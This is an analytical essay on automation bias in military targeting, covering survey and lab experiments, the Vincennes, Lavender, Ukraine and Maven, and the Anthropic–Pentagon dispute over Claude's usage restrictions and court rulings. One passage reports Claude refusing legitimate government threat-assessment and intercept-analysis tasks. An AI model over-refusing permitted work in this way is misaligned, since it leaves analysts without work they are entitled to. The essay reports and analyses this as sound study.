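Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine that is more reliable than oneself. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a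 suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

People changed their answer after 23 per cent of suggestions. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. The differences are modest, and three-quarters of respondents were in roughly the bottom third of the scale, so the figure for experts depends on relatively few people. Some of the suggestions were also right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who had got every practice round right changed their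 answer after 18 per cent of AI suggestions, while people who had got none right did so after more than 25 per cent.

A simulation of drone warfare produced much stronger effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. They then showed eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot then gave its own answer, which was chosen at random, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

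| | In a laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot's differed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer was right when the robot's had differed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants did worse than if they had tossed a coin. This was possible because the robot contradicted them at random. Their first answers were right 65 per cent of the time and there were only two options, so the robot was wrong in 65 per cent of disagreements. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Even a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box changed people's minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements.

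"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh name for this, because a sensible person in the participants' position might well defer to a machine built to process images. They rated their confidence in their memory at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. But the robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants assumed it was good at the task without any evidence. Those who thought it more intelligent deferred more. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the prospect of killing did make them more careful.

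An Australian experiment points the other way. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), trainee officers watched video clips in which someone carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached a comrade. The trainees, playing a gunner 500 metres away, had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the clips had been too easy to see, so they blurred them for another 27 trainees, and again found no significant effect.

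The trainees still made serious mistakes. When the screen showed a wrong label and the person wore military clothing, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if they held an oddly shaped camera. In the blurred clips, the figure for the camera was 20 per cent. The software did not mislead the trainees, but it did not help them either, since correct labels did not significantly reduce these errors. With only 27 people in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

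The two results may differ because of what people could see for themselves. The Australian trainees watched the person throughout and could ignore the label, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol and nothing to check it against. Much modern targeting resembles the second case, because an operator who receives a name or a set of coordinates often cannot see the intelligence behind it.

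### Machines that recommend killing

In these experiments the machine gave operators a fact, such as whether an image showed enemies, but a machine can also recommend an action, which involves a moral judgement. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked military cadets to play drone operators who had to weigh killing enemies against harming others. The cadets did one block of cases without help, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's recommendations influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets also said they felt less responsible when either AI was involved. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, based on how they perceived time, rose in the difficult cases, so how responsible people say they feel may not match their sense of having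 acted.

In a follow-up study of time pressure, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. They attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent of the difficult ones. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but they reported no effect of either AI or time pressure on how often people attacked. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at 75 on average without AI and 69 with it, and about two points lower again under time pressure. This drop is small and does not show that anyone deferred to the AI.

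Soldiers can also be dismissive of moral advice from a computer. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, American cadets worked with an AI adviser over three months, and many said it understood outcomes but not right and wrong. None of those who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly. This is modest evidence, since people rarely say they follow anything blindly, but it fits the idea that people defer more readily on facts than on morals. Resisting a machine's moral advice offers little protection if its factual claim that a man is a fighter settles the moral question.

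### The Vincennes

Writers on automation cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of a crew that trusted its computer too much. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), describes a command crew unwilling to challenge Aegis, the ship's combat system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give almost the opposite account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Fleischman, as already described, blames the software for reusing a tracking label.

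The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but several of the crew had reported that it was descending towards them. One had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had worked as designed, and attributed the mistake to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

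The tapes count against Singer's version, since Aegis had recorded the climb correctly and the crew believed something else. But Kahn and colleagues also go too far, because Aegis displayed data and left people to classify the aircraft, rather than identifying it as an airliner itself. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Aegis could therefore work exactly as its designers intended and still make the right answer slow to find. This helps explain why nobody corrected the crew's mistake in time, although stress explains why they made it.

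Rogers had every formal power that advocates of human control could ask for. He could have waited, and no machine recommended that he fire. But he lacked accurate information in a form his crew could use within four minutes.

### Lavender

The most serious allegation that operators approve targets in name only concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks or cross-references suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and felt he added nothing except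 a stamp of approval.

If both figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list had little or no connection to an armed group. Checking that a target is male would catch only errors where the software had confused a man with a woman, not those where a man had been listed because he shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 1,500 shifts at 20 minutes each.

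The Israeli army denies that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It says its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, also think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

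The public evidence does not establish how long a typical review took. The six anonymous officers may have described the worst practice rather than the usual one, and the army's statement describes rules that people may not have followed on a busy night. The account that Kahn and colleagues prefer would clear the reviewers of automation bias, but it is hardly reassuring, because if commanders set a low threshold, a reviewer who carefully confirms that each name meets it will approve the same wrong names as a careless one. Responsibility would then shift to whoever chose the threshold.

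### Volume and speed in Ukraine

Ukraine is the clearest example of how many targets software can produce. Its forces use systems such as Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta to combine reports from drones and other sensors and suggest what to attack. Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta with cutting the time between spotting a target and firing at it from about 20 minutes to one. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that another program, Avengers, detects about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or roughly one every 50 seconds. Many people share the work, and most detections do not lead to an attack.

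Even when a pilot chooses the target for a single drone, the scene may change before the drone strikes. A last-mile drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to reach a vehicle that its pilot has locked on to from 500 metres away. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot react to anything that happens in those seconds, such as a child walking up to the vehicle.

No published study measures how often Ukrainian operators wrongly accept a suggestion, but they may form a habit of trusting the software too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Near a front line without civilians, an operator may approve hundreds of correct suggestions in a row. If the unit then moves to a town where the same software is usually wrong, the operator will still trust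 it because it was right before.

American forces have also moved toward using fewer people for targeting. By 2024, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which finds and tracks possible targets, could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were probably not there to question targets. But an analyst who happens to know that a certain compound is a clinic can object only if they are still part of the cell.

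### How approval becomes nominal

Lack of time is the most obvious reason operators fail to use their own judgement. Salatino and colleagues summarise a study in which people screened luggage with the help of software and had either 9 or 4.5 seconds per bag. With less time, they were less accurate with or without the software, and they accepted many of its wrong suggestions. In another study, people used software to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions, and they noticed fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

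More time helps only if the operator has an independent source to check the machine's answer against, such as a live view, a list of protected buildings that the software did not use, or a colleague who has not yet seen that answer. A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion, and perhaps the image it was based on, can spend an hour on the file and learn nothing new. The Kabul drone team had eight hours and still misidentified its target.

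An operator can examine one doubtful target carefully, but with fifty in a queue has to decide which ones deserve attention, and the natural guide is the machine's own confidence score. The operator will then look hardest at the targets marked as uncertain and approve, with little scrutiny, any mistakes that received high confidence scores.

An operator can also lose more by refusing a target than by approving it. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A fairly good reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the right ones. That makes 95 refusals, 45 of which spare a real fighter. Some of those fighters will attack again, and a commander may ask why the reviewer let them go. The reviewer has also approved 50 wrong targets, but the dead may be recorded as enemies, so nobody asks about them. A reviewer who wanted to avoid criticism would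 soon learn to refuse less. Rewards can have the same effect. Ukrainian drone units earn points for filmed hits and exchange them for equipment, so a pilot who passes up a doubtful target also gives up possible points.

Sometimes an institution has already decided that its operators will rely on the machine. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to errors in the system's tracking and identification, and to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. It would be a little unfair to call the crews biased when they were following their unit's normal procedure.

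These causes tend to occur together. A commander who wants more strikes can at once shorten the reviews, enlarge the queue, lower the threshold and complain about refusals, without telling anyone to stop using their own judgement. The programmers may face the same demand, in the form of requests for software that proposes more targets. Both safeguards then weaken for the same reason, so the operator will be least able to catch the programmers' mistakes just when the programmers are making more of them.

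### Can training, better screens and slower procedures help?

The best evidence for training comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point, where Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested.

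This is encouraging, but training may not be the reason. The cadets had chosen a military career, took the test three years later than the civilians, and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, but the study was not an experiment on training, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. The cadets also didn't have to look after fifty aircraft at once or explain a refusal to a superior.

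Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that training does not eliminate algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful. They analysed 1,592 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560), so the figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

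There is less evidence that better interfaces help. Holbrook and colleagues recommend making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance, but its participants were planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants committed to an answer before receiving the robot's, and most still abandoned it when the robot's answer differed. Thinking first is unlikely to help much if people have little confidence in their own answers.

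Switching off targeting software now and then to keep operators in practice may not restore their independent judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images with the help of a biased AI and kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took it away. They seemed to have adopted its rule. An operator who has worked with a flawed targeting system for months might be a poor judge of its flaws, and an army would do better to have someone else check the system's results.

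Slower procedures have the most direct support, since the luggage and vehicle studies both found that people did better with more time. They are also the remedy armies are least likely to welcome, because armies buy such software largely for its speed. Delay could be fatal for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, but an officer deciding whether to bomb a man in his family home can often wait for a second source. If the man gets away, the army may have another chance to find him.

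## Can the builders hold a line against the state?

Even a well-designed safeguard works only while the army keeps it switched on. Armin Krishnan, a security scholar at East Carolina University, thinks engineers can certainly make autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war, but in an article for E-International Relations he worries about what governments will then do with them. A well-meaning government might give its robots ethical programming, then remove it when facing defeat in the hope of averting disaster, and the result could be a massacre. A criminal government could turn the robots on its own people. Krishnan argues that robots lack soldiers' normal inhibition against killing. My Lai shows how badly this inhibition can fail, but a government that relies on soldiers still has to find enough who will obey.

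A robot is also much easier to change than an army. Ethics in software consists of instructions about behaviour, so whoever controls the software can switch off a restriction for one mission, loosen it for all of them, or order robots built without it. Arkin's governor included an override. Deleting a rule from a program removes it completely, while soldiers who have learned not to shoot prisoners will still remember that after the policy changes.

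Krishnan's prediction is untested, because no army has publicly fielded anything like Arkin's governor, let alone removed it. He also sees reasons for restraint, since Western armies care about the law and bad publicity, and killing civilians undermines a counterinsurgency. These reasons carry less weight in a covert war, where few people find out what happened. American technology companies have also discovered that a government can want fewer restrictions even when it isn't close to defeat.

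### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. When its staff learned about this in 2018, several thousand signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and it published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

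The staff had changed their employer's policy, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Palantir, the data-analysis company that makes the Maven Smart System, became the main contractor.

Later protests achieved less. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Two Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

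Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Nobody outside the company could enforce it, so it depended on managers still thinking it worth keeping. Their reasons for dropping it were not obviously bad, and an engineer who feared a Chinese lead in military AI could sincerely have agreed with them.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, made the best-documented attempt by a developer to hold a line against the state. Claude is a general-purpose language model, not a weapon, but it can carry out tasks without step-by-step direction when people connect it to other software. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

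American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But those terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

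In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the restriction on weapons mainly on technical grounds, writing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

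Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said his many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

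Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the terms. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose this boycott. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

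Anthropic's restriction on weapons was narrower than its dispute with the Pentagon suggests. Its terms ruled out weapons that attack by themselves but not software that proposes targets faster than people can examine them, so they offered no protection against operators who approve targets in name only. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, the military continued to use Claude, mainly through the Maven Smart System, and relied on it heavily for targeting in the war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, though officers had probably prepared many of these strikes beforehand.

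### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each designation, and received opposite answers.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
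| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public criticism? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms in public. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her main evidence was Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

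The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the supply of vital technology during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation.

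The law that Katsas applied covers the danger that somebody will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that deliberately changing what a product does in this way is manipulating it, in the plain meaning of the word. Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the law concerns what a supplier does to the product's function, not why. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling the manipulation a "certainty" while having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

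Katsas then explained that the manipulation mattered to the military because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to his opinion as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only similarly subversive or deceptive acts because it follows sabotage and malicious functions in the law's list. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

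The wording allows both readings. An engineer can manipulate a design without deceiving anyone, and extracting data, another item on the list, need not be malicious either. But the majority's reading is too broad. Every AI company trains its models to do some things and not others. The National Law Review observes that a software provider able to cut off customers who do not pay might qualify too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the same question about a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection. If nearly every supplier fits the definition, the Secretary can choose which to exclude.

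This reading is a particular problem for anyone who relies on programmers' ethics. The customer can ignore a restriction that a company writes only into its contract, but a restriction that the company successfully trains into the product becomes evidence of a security risk. This argument presumably would not apply to an ethical governor that the Army had ordered, but it might apply to one that a manufacturer insisted on keeping against the Army's wishes.

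The different wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about manipulation, but not why they disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, noting that the Pentagon had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits. Michael's memo partly supports each court, since he complained about both the terms and the publicity. But Judge Lin was also considering Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which went far beyond keeping one product out of military systems. A contract dispute might explain the exclusion, but it can hardly explain why the government also stopped civilian agencies from using Claude.

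On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

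While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the court record, where only two restrictions were in dispute, or with RedState's report that Anthropic allowed weapons development.

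### The suppliers who said yes

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed in February to let the military use its models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Google followed in April, according to press reports. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

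Some of these companies kept limits in their contracts. OpenAI's published contract language allowed "all lawful purposes", but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Google's contract reportedly stated that its AI was not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

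OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than it looks because it refers to the Pentagon's own policy. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, the clause would restrict less, and nobody would have to renegotiate the contract. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was hardly a neutral judge of a competitor. OpenAI may have more practical control than Anthropic in one respect. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared employees involved, whereas Anthropic handed over a finished model.

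Competition makes a supplier's refusal much less effective than an operator's. When several people must all act before a weapon fires, any one of them can stop it by refusing, but a company that refuses to supply software can't stop the government from getting it from a willing competitor. Suppose five companies make good enough models and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. All five would refuse only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the government would find a supplier about two-thirds of the time, even though each company is likely to refuse.

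The companies' decisions are not independent either. Judge Lin thought the government had made a public example of Anthropic, presumably for an audience of other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment. But an example can also inspire people, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. It estimated that the government's measures might cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but the D.C. Circuit noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A drone maker that sells only to its own country's army would probably not survive the same treatment, however principled its engineers were.

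A supplier's refusal can still delay the military. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, and the military kept using it in a war that began days after he had called the company a danger. Replacing a leading language model that many systems depend on is slow and expensive. Replacing the recognition software in a small drone is much easier. Developers have published capable programs that anyone can download and retrain, so a militia that wants its drones to find pickup trucks does not need a supplier's consent.

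### What the developer controls after delivery

Once Anthropic has delivered a model for military use, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what people ask it to do, according to company evidence that the government did not answer. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests and approves each new version before using it. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, which would be a serious danger if it were possible. In March, Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told the California court that the company might manipulate the software so that it did not work as the military expected. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere after delivery.

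The same evidence shows that a developer keeps little control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms on military use. The military's version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. If an officer had connected Claude to an armed drone and let it choose targets, Anthropic would probably have learned of it through news reports, if at all.

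Even so, the terms had some effect. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two promises when it could have broken them in secret, presumably because its officials and contractors take contracts seriously or feared a leak. A contractual promise therefore offers some protection when the customer is broadly law-abiding, but it would offer very little in the situation Krishnan describes, in which a government expects to lose a war.

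Training is the one restriction that stays with the model after delivery, but it is imprecise. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the court record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. None of these tasks is an autonomous attack or mass surveillance. An analyst studying a terrorist's messages must read descriptions of violence, and a model trained to avoid such material may refuse legitimate work. This is Miller's problem with proxies again, although here the error was to refuse too much. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers point out that Anthropic resolved these problems, but the majority still counted them against the company. The Pentagon can also test a model for trained refusals and reject it if it has them.

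### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

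The government also had some reason to fear that the restrictions could delay urgent military decisions. Michael testified that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. If he is right, an officer under missile attack might have had to wait for the company's approval, and people could have died during the delay. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

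Officials were also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The court record does not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. But a commander who heard about the question could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic would object to a future operation.

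When Katsas and Rao heard the case in May, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic would mostly agree, but it saw Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, while the government saw it as a reason to distrust the supplier. The government's conclusion is harder to defend, because its lawyers conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. If unpredictability alone justified excluding Claude, it would also justify excluding the models that replaced it.

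Anthropic's two restrictions raise different questions of authority. The restriction on autonomous weapons was largely a safety warning, like a manufacturer's warning that an aircraft is unsafe in icy weather, and giving such a warning does not claim command over the military. The Pentagon could test whether the warning was true, and it might stop being true as models improved. The restriction on surveillance was more political. Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, but in a democracy the legislature should decide how to update it. His company had no more authority than anyone else to settle that question for the country, though it could still decline to help.

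The military's authority over its decisions does not by itself justify punishing a company for refusing to sell. Amodei accepted that the military, rather than private companies, makes those decisions, and he offered to help it stop using his company's products. Thayer's argument is much stronger against a supplier who stays and tries to control operations than against one who refuses the terms and leaves, especially when other suppliers are available.

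Making developers the main safeguard would raise a serious problem even if they could succeed. Developers who could reliably stop a government from using a weapon unethically could also stop it for worse reasons. An executive might refuse to let an army defend an ally because the company did business with the attacker, or because the executive sympathised with the other side. Voters could do little about it. Treating programmers' ethics as a sufficient safeguard therefore means accepting that a few private individuals would have that much power over war.

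The government's claim to be accountable is weakest in covert wars, because voters cannot judge attacks that officials hide from them, as the US military hid the 2019 bombing in Syria. A promise to use AI only lawfully also depends on who interprets the law. The Justice Department approved waterboarding in 2002, so the CIA could have told a supplier that it was asking only for a lawful use.

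## What would meaningful human control require?

Programmers and the companies that employ them cannot reliably stop an army that wants to attack. Many governments and campaigners have therefore proposed a rule about the attack itself, called meaningful human control. It requires that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to be truly their own act. Most delegations at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have stressed that human control is important in some form, but they have not agreed on what would make it meaningful.

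### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" with a 2013 paper on its own government's policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit the group with using it first, although Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, found it in an article on robotic warfare from more than a decade earlier. Diplomats had been stuck on where automation ends and autonomy begins, and the phrase let them instead discuss what people should do. It was also vague enough for governments with opposing views to use. It remains vague, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes the concept as still contested among lawyers.

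Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, and the political scientist Heather Roff tried to fill in the content for diplomats. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. From these premises they derive four requirements:

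- The technology is predictable and reliable, and people can find out why it acts as it does.
- The user knows what outcome they want, how the weapon works and what is around the target.
- A person starts the attack while that information is still current, and there is a way to intervene in time.
- Identifiable people answer for the result and know in advance that they will.

Roff and Moyes apply these requirements to each attack separately. The laws of war place duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a general who approves a month of operations has not controlled every strike in it. A weapon that has finished one attack may not begin another until a person orders it to. But the law does not define how large an attack can be. An attack can include several targets, and an army with long-range drones might describe a week of hunting across a province as a single attack. Roff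 and Moyes anticipated this problem, and wanted the new standard partly to stop armies from defining an attack too broadly.

Horowitz and Scharre offer a less demanding definition. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure their action is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and its operators must have trained with it. The definition does not require that anyone be able to intervene after launch. Horowitz and Scharre wanted it to fit weapons already in use, such as the missile that a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds and depends entirely on sensors and computers, yet they count this as meaningful control. Their approach is realistic, since armies would never accept a standard that outlawed most of their missiles, but it assumes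 that present practice is good enough.

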